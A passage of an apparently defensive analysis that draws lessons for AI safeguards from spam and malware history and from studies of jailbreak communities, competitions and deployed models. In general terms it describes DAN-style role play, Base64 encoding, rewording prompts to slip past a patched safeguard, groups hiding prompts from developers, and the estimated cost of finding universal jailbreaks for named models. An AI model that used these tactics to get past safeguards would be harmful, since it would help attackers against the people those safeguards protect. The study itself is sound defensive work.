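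Bank accounts were harder to replace. Levchenko and colleagues found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the goods in their study. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) puts the number at three, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, and adds that the expense kept spammers from changing banks often. It also warns that closing these banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from severe setbacks before. The study's purchases show how much the business depended on a few banks in 2010, but not how long spammers would need to find new ones.

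### What one success is worth

Filters and pressure on payments work against spam partly because each message earns so little. In 2008 researchers took over part of a botnet to count its sales. Press coverage listed by ICIR, an internet research centre in California, put the result at one success per 12.5 million messages. Suppose, using invented figures, that each sale earns the spammer $50 and that sending a million messages costs $3. A million messages then bring in an average of $4, for a profit of $1. If a better filter halves the number of messages that people see, the same million bring in $2 and the spammer loses $1, even though the filter still misses many messages.

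Spammers can try to make up for blocked messages by sending more mail at lower cost. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues describe filtering as one reason that spammers recruited botnets and sent ever more mail to stay profitable. But the added volume gives providers more examples to learn from, while the spammers' method has to keep working long enough to reach millions of people.

A jailbreak can be worth much more. Suppose one useful answer is worth $10,000 to an attacker, each attempt costs $1, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. The attacker spends an average of $100 per success. Halving the success rate raises this to $200, which is still far below $10,000. To make the attack unprofitable, the defender would have to reduce the success rate to less than one in 10,000. An attacker who wants to cause harm rather than make money may continue even then.

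The harm from a miss differs just as much. If a filter catches 99% of spam, someone who is sent 50 spam messages a day will see about one every two days, which is a small nuisance. If a safeguard against help with biological weapons stopped 99% of attempts, 200 attempts would still produce two successes on average. A mail provider that updates its filter after the first thousand copies of a message can still stop millions more, but an AI developer cannot take back an answer that has already given an attacker what they needed.

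Some misuse of AI models is much closer to spam. A group that uses a chatbot to write thousands of scam messages needs continued access and earns little from each message. It also sends many similar requests, which the developer can find. A safeguard that misses some requests but improves every few days could make such an operation unprofitable, especially if the developer also closes the group's accounts and blocks its means of payment.

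## The record of malware detection

Malicious software, or malware, takes more work to rewrite than a scam message, so attackers have more reason to reuse it. Researchers keep large collections of malware samples labeled by date, and have measured how much malware attackers reuse and how quickly a detector trained on old samples goes out of date.

### New files from old code

Antivirus programs traditionally look for signatures, patterns taken from known malicious files. A file that does the same thing but looks different can escape detection. *Lines of Malicious Code* (Lindorfer, Di Federico and colleagues) cites a count of 73,000 new malware samples a day in 2011, most of them repackaged or slightly updated versions of older ones.

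Researchers tracked 16 malware samples that could update themselves over the internet, drawn from 11 families (groups of programs with a common origin), to see what an update changes. From September 2011 to April 2012, they ran each sample for a few minutes about once a day in a sandbox (a monitored test system) and kept every new version, collecting 381 different programs. Consecutive versions shared between 66% and 95% of their code on average, depending on the sample. A typical update added an estimated 100 to 300 lines of code that no earlier version contained, although some added thousands.

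The team also ran each version through VirusTotal, a service that scanned files with 43 antivirus engines. In the Kelihos family, whenever more engines began to detect the current version, its developers released a new one that few engines recognised. They seem to have been monitoring detection and revising the program only when they had to. Some parts of a program could stay the same for months. In the Gamarue family, the code that downloads and runs further files almost never changed.

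Malware authors also copy code from each other. *MASCOT* (2025) collected the source code of 6,032 Windows malware programs from GitHub and traced copied functions to draw the programs' family trees. Many of the programs were variants of known malware.

The easiest way to make old malware look new is to pack it. A packer compresses or encrypts the program and attaches a short routine that restores the original when someone runs it. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) explains that malware writers can do this several times with different packers. Lindorfer and colleagues mention Russian forums that offered $2,000 to $5,000 a month to people who could write packers that antivirus engines did not yet detect. Someone who encodes a harmful request in Base64 does much the same thing, except that the language model restores the original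 instead of an attached routine.

Defenders can't block every packed file, because honest developers also pack their software to speed up downloads or protect their code. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) warns that a classifier can easily learn to treat packed files as malicious, since most of those in its training data are. Classifiers can still do well on packed files if they were trained on files from similar packers. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) found that its models handled off-the-shelf packers, but cautioned that attackers could design new ones to defeat such models.

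*Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) helps explain why. When every file in its experiment was packed, the classifier relied mostly on certificates and text that harmless files tend to contain, and made little use of what the programs did. An attacker who copied those features into a malicious file could presumably get it past the classifier, much as spammers did with innocent words.

### Testing detectors in time order

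By 2018 researchers had reported scores of up to 0.99 for detectors of Android malware. The score was F1, the measure Sangfor used, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines precision p (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall r (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this success came from how researchers ran their tests. Researchers usually shuffled all their apps, trained the detector on nine tenths and tested it on the rest, so a detector could train on apps from 2016 and be tested on apps from 2014. Because malware comes in families, the detector has probably trained on a relative of almost every malicious app in the test, including apps from families that no defender had encountered at the time.

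The team collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 and tested two published detectors. DREBIN uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses the order in which an app's functions call each other. With shuffled data, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid scored 0.83. When the team trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, DREBIN scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid scored 0.32. A deep learning detector that used DREBIN's features scored 0.64 on the same test.

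Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test.

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test.
- In each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must have the same range of dates. Otherwise the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, as the spam filters trained on mismatched mail did.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android. A detector that flagged every app would have an F1 of 0.18 at that share, but 0.95 if nine in ten test apps were malicious.

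They also introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT, that sums up how well a detector lasts. If f₁, f₂, …, f_N are its scores in N successive months, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 over four months has an AUT of 0.65, which is the mean of the averages of neighbouring months (0.8, 0.65 and 0.5). A detector that scored 0.65 every month would have the same AUT but do worse in the first two months and better in the last two, so the monthly scores matter as well. DREBIN beat the deep learning detector for the first few months and then fell behind, so it might suit a team that retrains often, but a team that can't retrain should not choose it.

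Antivirus companies revise their labels as they learn more, so a test that trains a detector on the revised labels uses information that nobody had when the files first appeared. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) found that this mistake alone raised the measured detection rate from 72% to 91%, at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

### Decay over twelve years

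*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), the longest test so far, shows how much an unchanged detector's performance can fall. It uses about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. The researchers trained four standard kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a first test. The table gives the range across the four detectors.

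| Date of the test apps | Malicious apps missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7–4.8% | 2.6–4.1% |
| 2016–2017 | 51–56% | 1.9–4.7% |
| 2018–2025 | 64–70% | 1.1–1.7% |

In the later years, the detectors missed most of the malware while raising fewer false alarms than at the start. An operator who heard only about false alarms would have thought the detectors were improving. About 37% of the apps were malicious, far more than in real use, but the miss rate and the false alarm rate don't depend on that share.

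Most of the loss in detection came within about three years, and it can level off. On an older collection, one of the four detectors missed 22% of malware in the first year after training, 48% in the second and an average of 45% over the next four years.

Some of this decay had causes other than attackers. Android gained new functions and harmless apps changed, so a detector from 2014 would have become less accurate even if malware authors had never tried to evade it. The results also varied widely from year to year.

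*McNdroid* (2026), which covers the same years, examined whether other kinds of evidence stay useful for longer. It compared the contents of an app's files, its behaviour in a sandbox and the pattern of calls between its functions. Detection got worse over time, but a detector that combined all three held up better over long gaps than one that used the best single kind.

### Setting aside or labelling the doubtful cases

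A detector that can recognize when an app is unlike its training data could refer the app to an expert instead of guessing. A system called Transcend did this, and *Transcending Transcend* (2020) describes an improved version that outperformed rival methods on five years of malware. The system measures how unusual a new app is, then computes a credibility score, which is the share of known apps with the same label that are even more unusual. If the detector labels an app harmless but only 3 of 100 known harmless apps are more unusual, the credibility is 3%, so the system quarantines the app until an expert can examine it.

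Quarantine creates work for human experts, and it helps only if the detector is unsure about the apps it would misclassify. When Pendlebury and colleagues added a rejection rule to DREBIN, its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.72, but experts would have had to examine 10,283 apps over two years, or about 430 a month. The same rule lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.28.

Experts can also label a few apps each month for the detector to retrain on. In active learning, the detector selects these apps, usually the ones it is least certain about. Pendlebury and colleagues found that labelling 1% of the test apps this way (709 apps) raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82, so the 709 labels were enough for more than half of that gain. Even with every app labelled each month, DREBIN scored well below the 0.91 it had reached on shuffled data, because each month brought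 malware it had not yet trained on.

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of apps. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months, and without updates it missed an average of 38% of malware over the following years. They also improved detection without using more labels.

Their method trains the detector to place similar apps close together, with members of the same malware family closest of all. The method treats an app as doubtful if its predicted label fits badly with the labels of nearby apps. Each month, analysts label the most doubtful apps, and training continues from the existing detector instead of starting again. This gives the few new examples more influence among tens of thousands of old ones.

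The team tested the detector each month on the following month's apps, with two collections.

| Labels per month | Missed, 2013–2018 | Falsely flagged | Missed, 2020–2021 | Falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 0.52% | 27.7% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 0.44% | 27.4% | 0.41% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 0.48% | 27.7% | 0.39% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 0.50% | 21.5% | 0.31% |

On the older collection, the smallest budget, 50 labels a month, cut the share of missed malware by more than half. A simpler method needed 400 labels a month to reach about the same F1. On the newer collection, the detector still missed more than a quarter of malware with 200 labels a month and did only somewhat better with 400. A budget that is enough in one period may therefore be too small in another.

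Chen and colleagues used VirusTotal's later verdicts to simulate the analysts, so the labels arrived at once and were about as accurate as labels made in hindsight can be. Real analysts are slower and make mistakes, but a detector can't safely do without them. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier system that trained on its own labels, and its errors quickly corrupted its training. A self-labelling jailbreak detector had a milder form of this problem when it started with too little data.

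Later work has kept monthly labelling but tried to reduce the effort it takes. *HYDRA* (2026) tests limits of 50 to 400 labels a month. *CITADEL* (2025) and *SEED* (2026) also learn from unlabelled apps. *SEED* found that the kind of training Chen and colleagues used generally did worse when only part of the data had labels.

All these methods depend on the detector's estimate of its own uncertainty. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) found that more elaborate methods do not reliably improve this estimate. In some settings, a simple neural network's confidence score predicted mistakes at least as well as the scores from systems built to handle change.

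### Malware written with AI

Language models could make new variants much easier to produce, since they can write in minutes the few hundred lines of code that a typical update used to need. So far the known cases have changed detection less than one might expect. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, analysed 405 samples for Palo Alto Networks, a security company. They ranged from malware that merely imitated an AI brand to programs that let a language model decide what to do next. Only 12 had turned up on computers running the company's protection software. The other 97% or so existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and many came from researchers or security tests.

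McBroom reports that the company's products blocked every sample used against a customer, because AI had changed how people wrote the code but not what it did when it ran. The company sells these products, and its records don't include attacks it missed. The collection probably also leaves out malware made with AI that shows no sign of it.

According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), an attacker used stolen credentials to log in to a company network in June 2026 and ran a script, apparently written by AI, that listed the network's users and computers. Signatures don't work against a script that exists only once, but the rest of the attack followed a familiar pattern that a defender could have noticed by watching for it.

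Future malware may also learn as it spreads. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a research prototype that its makers hope will help people prepare for such attacks.

### How long attacks go unnoticed

Some attacks remain unknown for far longer than phishing pages do. A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed, so the software's maker has usually had no chance to fix it. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras measured how long such attacks last. They took flaws that had since become public, identified malicious files that exploited each one, and then searched old download records from 11 million computers for the earliest appearance of those files.

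Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Their later article, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), reports that nobody had previously known of zero-day attacks on 11 of the flaws. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and eWeek gives a range of 19 days to 30 months.

Eighteen cases are too few for a precise average. The true average may well be longer, because the method can't find flaws that were still secret in 2012. The 312-day average also covers only the time before disclosure. The full time to patch is longer, since a company then has to write a repair and get customers to install it.

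Antivirus engines usually detect ordinary malware sooner, but they can take a long time to agree on a file. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that the engines' verdicts settle only after about a year, which is one reason their 2018 study used no apps newer than 2016.

An AI company could measure its own delays the way Bilge and Dumitras did. After learning of a new jailbreak strategy, the company could search stored conversations for its first use. This would show the true patch time, at least for strategies the company eventually discovers and conversations it has kept.

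### Applying the record to language models

The rules for time-ordered testing also apply to safety training. A developer that wants to know how long a model's safety training will stay effective should test the model on attacks that appeared after the training ended and publish the results by month as a curve. The test should also include harmless requests from the same months. Shuffling old and new jailbreaks together would repeat the mistake that made DREBIN look nearly solved.

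Small labelling budgets should help AI developers too, but the malware figures are too optimistic for them. One in ten Android apps in these tests was malicious, so a random 200 would include about 20 malicious ones. If one request in a thousand is an attack, 200 random requests will usually include none, so the developer depends almost entirely on choosing well which requests to label. False alarms are also a bigger problem when attacks are so rare. With 200 labels a month, Chen and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 0.48% of harmless apps in the older collection, which is higher than the rate that limited the use of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Chatbot users also expect answers in seconds, so the developer can't hold a doubtful request until an expert has time to read it.

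Malware has to run to do harm, which makes it vulnerable in a way that many jailbreaks are not. However its author disguises the file, the program must eventually do something like steal passwords or encrypt the disk, and a defender can watch for that. An attacker is also less free to change the code, because it must still work afterward. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used a language model to make variants of ten known malware programs, and had to examine whether the variants still worked and how much human effort it took to correct the model's errors.

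Detecting malware by its behaviour is harder on real computers than in a sandbox. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) reports that detectors trained on sandbox records catch about 95% of malware in other sandbox records, but such a detector caught about 17% in records from real computers. Training on records from real computers raised this to 49%, and further improvements raised it to 52%. Some malware recognises a sandbox and behaves differently there, so a detector can learn to recognise behaviour unrelated to the attack.

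The closest equivalent for language models is an AI agent that has obeyed a prompt injection. To do harm, the agent has to take an action such as sending a file, making a payment or changing a password, and the company that runs it can check each action however the attacker worded the instructions. With a jailbroken chatbot, the developer can observe nothing after the answer, which the attacker may have asked for in code or in harmless-looking pieces. Any harmful act comes later, on the attacker's computer or in a laboratory.

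## Observation of jailbreak communities and competitions

Many people who jailbreak chatbots post their prompts for anyone to use. Together they can maintain a library of strategies that few could maintain alone. One user posts a prompt that worked, others comment on whether it still does and vote for their favourites, and somebody posts a new version when the old one fails. Newcomers can use the library without having attacked a model themselves. Because much of this happens in public, researchers can follow a method from its first post through its later versions.

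### The "Do Anything Now" study

In the first systematic study, *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. Users had presented 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, discussed strategy with other members, and quickly moved its prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. This user did by hand much of what MemoAttack and similar programs do automatically.

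Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 families. About nine in ten were small, and on average these appeared in two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest appeared in seven sources and lasted 208 days on average. The researchers suggest that effective prompts spread further because users copy them and write variants, while the rest soon disappear.

Their tests support this only weakly. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 large families drew a prohibited answer in 69% of attempts, compared with 64% for a sample of 129 prompts from the small families. But 27% of the tested prompts from the large families succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of those from the small ones. A developer that blocked only the large families would still have left many effective prompts in circulation.

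### How prompts spread

New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. A developer that watched those platforms could have used the time to prepare a patch before less experienced users found the prompt. This head start may not have lasted, because from September 2023 more than 75% of new jailbreaks came from the websites, and two of the newest large families of jailbreaks appeared only on one of them, FlowGPT.

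The dates are also less exact than they look. The best-known family is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which asks the model to play a character with no rules. Shen and colleagues first found it on 8 January 2023, but Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT Into Breaking Its Own Content* traces it to a Reddit user the previous December. The study therefore missed the start of even this family by at least a week.

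The "Anarchy" family of prompts spread much more slowly, circulating on Discord for 109 days before reaching the websites and 142 days before reaching Reddit. Members had asked each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, and Shen and colleagues think the delay may have been intentional.

This differs from saving an unused jailbreak for a more capable model, since members could use the prompts the whole time. They gave up a wider audience for a better chance that each prompt would keep working as members used it. It is unclear whether this worked, because the study did not measure when OpenAI learned of the prompts.

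The researchers could observe the delay only because they had access to the Discord server and the prompts eventually left it. They found their six servers through a public directory. A group that stayed out of such directories and never leaked its prompts would not appear in the data, so the true average delay is probably longer than 23 days.

### New versions and a late patch

DAN went through many numbered versions. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, tested four of them, along with 74 other prompts from JailbreakChat. They combined each prompt with 40 questions on eight prohibited topics and asked each question five times, for 200 attempts per prompt on each model.

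Two of the topics, political campaigning and government decisions, were useless as tests because the model answered those questions every time, even without a jailbreak. The last column of the table excludes them.

| Version | Date listed | Successes in 200 attempts | Successes on the other six topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 | 43 of 150 (29%) |
| DAN 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 | 146 of 150 (97%) |
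| DAN 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 | 147 of 150 (98%) |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 | 150 of 150 (100%) |

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to OpenAI blocking the older versions and users writing new ones that got through. That is plausible, but the table can't confirm it. The team compared the versions in a single round of tests, so DAN 5.0 may have been a weaker prompt from the beginning. Three of the four versions also have the same date, which is more likely to be the upload date than the date they were written. The dates are therefore weak evidence of how fast users responded.

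Shen and colleagues ran a better test by trying the same prompts on successive versions of GPT-3.5. They combined five prompts from each of the 11 large families with 390 questions on 13 prohibited topics. The table gives the share of attempts that the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
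| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The values in the first column are high because GPT-3.5 freely answered questions on topics such as political lobbying and financial advice. The March version answered 5% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52% with an average one.

The June version was hardly any more resistant, although it came out more than five months after the study's first DAN prompt. The November version blocked most of the prompts, apparently by recognising the prompts themselves. When the researchers put a blocked jailbreak in front of a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 is, the model refused that too. They suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

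The safeguard was easy to get around. Altering 10% of the words in the most effective prompt raised its success rate from 48% to 86%. The researchers usually needed fewer than ten rewrites to beat the original wording. Three unaltered prompts from the smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

In the earlier illustration of patching, this would correspond to a patch time of many months and a high chance that the attacker returns with a variant. Developers can now patch much faster, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The tests also measure only what a rewrite could achieve, not how many users tried one.

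Users kept revising their jailbreak prompts, which grew longer over the year. Length peaked in June, September and November, the months in which OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. But Shen and colleagues found no significant relationship between a prompt's length and its success. Most users could not run hundreds of controlled tests, so they may have kept adding text that made no difference.

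Of the 78 prompts that Liu and colleagues examined, 76 relied at least partly on some form of pretending, such as role play or an imaginary experiment. As with MemoAttack's library, the prompts varied mostly in wording, so a defence that covered pretending would have affected nearly all of them. It would also have affected many honest users. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories.

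### What votes can measure

Votes on JailbreakChat showed which prompts users preferred. Users could change their votes later, so a prompt that stopped working could lose its lead. Piet and colleagues recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site, made between February and December 2023, and estimated the counts for days without an archived copy.

They based their simulation of users on these counts. If prompt i has vᵢ net votes (votes up minus votes down), a novice picks it with probability

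vᵢ / Σ vⱼ,

where the sum covers every prompt with a positive count. An experienced user follows the latest trend, so the same formula applies with the rate at which each prompt is gaining votes in place of its total. Suppose one prompt has 500 net votes and gains 2 a day, while another has 50 and gains 20 a day. The novice picks the first 91% of the time, and the experienced user picks the second 91% of the time. A developer that tracked only the totals would be slow to notice what the more dangerous users had moved on to.

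Votes are a poor guide to how well a prompt works on other models. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the three prompts with the most votes on nine models, using 160 prohibited questions. One prompt succeeded on 62% of the questions on average. The other two succeeded on 43%, but the models answered 42% of the same questions without any jailbreak.

These averages combine very different results across models. The best of the three prompts succeeded on every question to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, and on 99% of those to GPT-3.5. It never succeeded on Meta's Llama 3, although that model answered 39% of the questions when asked directly. Llama 3 had probably learned to recognise the famous prompt and refuse any question that came with it. An attacker who used the most popular prompt on Llama 3 would have done worse than one who asked directly. The votes may still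 have been accurate when users cast them in 2023, mostly after trying the prompts on ChatGPT.

Users' labels can also be unreliable. When Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 prompts in a version of Shen and colleagues' data, they confirmed only about 900 as general jailbreaks that work with any request. After a keyword search, they discarded 1,036 prompts, all from FlowGPT, because these were long role-play scenarios, often written to get one kind of explicit story. The apparent move from forums to websites in late 2023 may therefore partly reflect a change in what people were posting.

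### Where the groups meet now

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data. It had over 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit cited its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. At about the same time, the social network X announced new terms that forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls. The terms take effect on 15 January 2026, and users who break them can lose their accounts.

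PiunikaWeb reports that many of the displaced users went to Discord and that some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can shut down. In the 2023 data, prompts that started on Discord took longer to reach other platforms, so fewer newcomers should come across them. But developers and researchers should also find them later, which would delay any patch. The ban probably hinders casual users more than it hinders the few dozen persistent ones.

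Members also share finished results. The Star (2025) describes a WIRED investigation into Reddit users who made fake bikini pictures of real women with Google's and OpenAI's tools. One user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to alter it. Another replied with the fake, so the first user didn't need to learn how to make it. Reddit removed the request and the reply after WIRED reported them.

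This case required little skill. In limited tests, WIRED found that basic requests in plain English could produce such pictures. Some of what these groups share is just the knowledge that a safeguard has a gap, and a developer can close such a gap without anticipating a clever strategy.

Similar groups meet on the messaging service Telegram. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, a commentary on reporting by the news site 404 Media, argues that xAI made its Grok image tool easier to probe by leaving it relatively open-ended. Pictures made in the Grok app are not public unless a user shares a link, and WIRED reviewed a cache of about 1,200 such links. Investigations like these document harm to real people, which a collection of prompts cannot do, but they depend on what members chose to share and do not show how often attempts fail.

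### Published research as a second channel

Attackers can also learn from scientific papers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 258 papers on jailbreaking from the end of November 2022 to the start of November 2024, or about 11 a month. Most come from four curated reading lists, so the full number is higher. The 258 papers include 12 benchmarks and presumably many papers about defences, so they don't all describe new attacks.

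Across jailbreaking and two related topics, 87% of benchmark papers had an official public code repository, compared with 44% of other papers. Some of the benchmark repositories contained answers from successful jailbreaks, with no warning or access control. The poor quality of the code gave some protection, since only 39% of the benchmark repositories ran without changes.

AI coding agents are making it easier to turn published jailbreak papers into working attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* describes a system in which one agent turns a paper into a detailed plan, a second writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan and sends it back if anything is missing. The system reproduced 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Its success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, some higher and some lower. The agents reproduced eight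 of the attacks from the text of the paper alone, so withholding code would not have stopped them.

The researchers built this system for defenders, who otherwise wait weeks or months for engineers to add a new attack to their tests. An attacker could build something similar, since AutoRedTeamer already reads papers automatically. Developers should expect attackers to have working code on the day a paper appears. Both sides start from the same text, but the attacker only has to run the attack, while the developer has to design a defence, test it for false alarms and deploy it.

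Forum users and researchers borrow from each other. Several automated attacks start with prompts that people had posted online and mutate them. In the *JailbreakRadar* tests, Chu and colleagues found that this shared origin makes the attacks easier to block. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, cut the success rate of every attack built on such prompts to 1% or less, including one that had averaged 87% without a defence. Success rates fell much less for PAIR (from 64% to 56%) and TAP (from 65% to 59%), which generate their prompts from scratch. A large library of jailbreak prompts can therefore lose most of its value at once if its entries derive from the same few prompts.

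### Carrying an attack to another model

In 2023, an attack that worked on one leading model often worked on the next. Liu and colleagues tested 78 collected prompts on the six topics that OpenAI restricted, and the prompts succeeded in 83% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 66% on GPT-4. The most effective prompts transferred less reliably. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts and found that 15 succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, but only five of those did so on GPT-4.

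Results on later models are more uneven. *Jailbreak Foundry* tested its 30 attacks on ten models with the same questions and judge. Success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94% and averaged 29.5%. Attacks that present a request in a formal structure, such as computer code, averaged 65% on GPT-5.1 but only 2% on GPT-OSS-120B, although OpenAI made both models. An attacker who brings a library to a new model should therefore expect many entries to fail and a few to work very well, and would benefit from recording which strategies suit which models.

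Public competitions show how human attackers work more clearly than forums do, because the organisers can record failed attempts as well as successful ones. If the contestants in Nasr and colleagues' study had pooled their attacks, even the best of those who tried all 29 scenarios would have gained solutions to about seven they had not solved. Prize money gives contestants a reason to keep their methods secret, whereas forum members gain standing by sharing them.

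Competition attacks can also go out of date. None of the human attacks from the 2025 prompt injection competition worked on GPT-5.6, although GPT-Red still found a few new attacks that did. Replaying old attacks shows whether their exact wording still works, but not what the same contestants could have done with the same strategies and a few hours of access to the new model.

Contestants also work towards goals that the organisers chose, and their attacks count as soon as they meet the organisers' definition of success. A criminal needs a result that is useful outside a test and has to get it before the provider closes the account. A competition therefore probably overstates what the same people could achieve against a live service. But a competition has a closing date, whereas some of the accounts that Shen and colleagues followed kept working on their prompts for most of a year without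 any prize.

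## The record of deployed AI systems

A deployed model stays exposed to attackers for as long as its developer offers it, unlike a competition, which ends on a set date. Its security depends on how quickly attackers can break its safeguards and how quickly the developer can repair them. Figures on the time needed to break safeguards are much easier to find than figures on the time needed to repair them.

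### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts try to break AI systems' safeguards and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to help with biological misuse. This took ten minutes on the older system, because a publicly known method worked. It took more than seven hours on the newer one, because the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

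This fortyfold increase comes from a single pair of systems in one of the best-defended areas. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Once jailbroken, the models gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The increase may understate how much the defences improved, because the testers were improving too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) explained that the team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. The team has spent years testing models from most of the leading companies, so it is itself an attacker that learns across campaigns.

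Progress was also uneven across types of harm and across companies. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours.

Most of these differences came from how much work companies had put into safeguards. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. AISI notes that greater capability can help the attacker, who can use a language or code that the model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not. The Base64 attack on GPT-4 exploited a similar gap.

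Results from 2026 differ even more. AISI's testers often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack tasks on GPT-5.6. Several teams, including AISI's, spent thousands of hours in total testing Claude Fable 5 before its launch without finding one, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. These results only roughly show how the models compare, because the two sets of testers had different access and Anthropic was defending its model against a government order. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

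The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak may soon be a less useful measure of a system's defenses, because programs can do more of the searching. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Old jailbreaks on new models

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's announcement of the tests by Timm and colleagues, estimates what an attacker with the group's toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every area tested, and $24 was enough to find one for cyberattacks alone. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The estimate was more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on which the team had found no universal jailbreak.

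A universal jailbreak works on most requests in its area, so an attacker can spread its cost over many answers. If each answer is worth $10,000 to the attacker, as in the earlier comparison with spam, paying $14,000 would not be worthwhile for one answer, but two would more than cover the cost. The attacker could also switch to a cheaper model that has the necessary capabilities.

The prices are for an attacker with little skill. On some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Some working jailbreaks used parts from public forums and code repositories, and FAR.AI estimated that anyone could find those parts in about fifteen minutes.

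A more direct test of a strategy library is to try the same jailbreaks on successive models. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, did this with three Anthropic models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on the day of its release. If 0DIN used much the same collection each time, about 70% of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 still worked on Opus 4.8, and about 12% of those still worked on Fable 5.

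The count for Fable 5 is a minimum because the model was suspended before testing was finished. The 11 jailbreaks may have been narrow, since Anthropic's testers had found no universal jailbreak. The counts come from a company with an interest in showing that jailbreaks are a continuing problem. Still, they suggest that how long a saved jailbreak keeps working varies greatly from one release to the next. Most of an attacker's collection would have still worked on Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 would have blocked most of it.

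### Classifiers as replaceable layers

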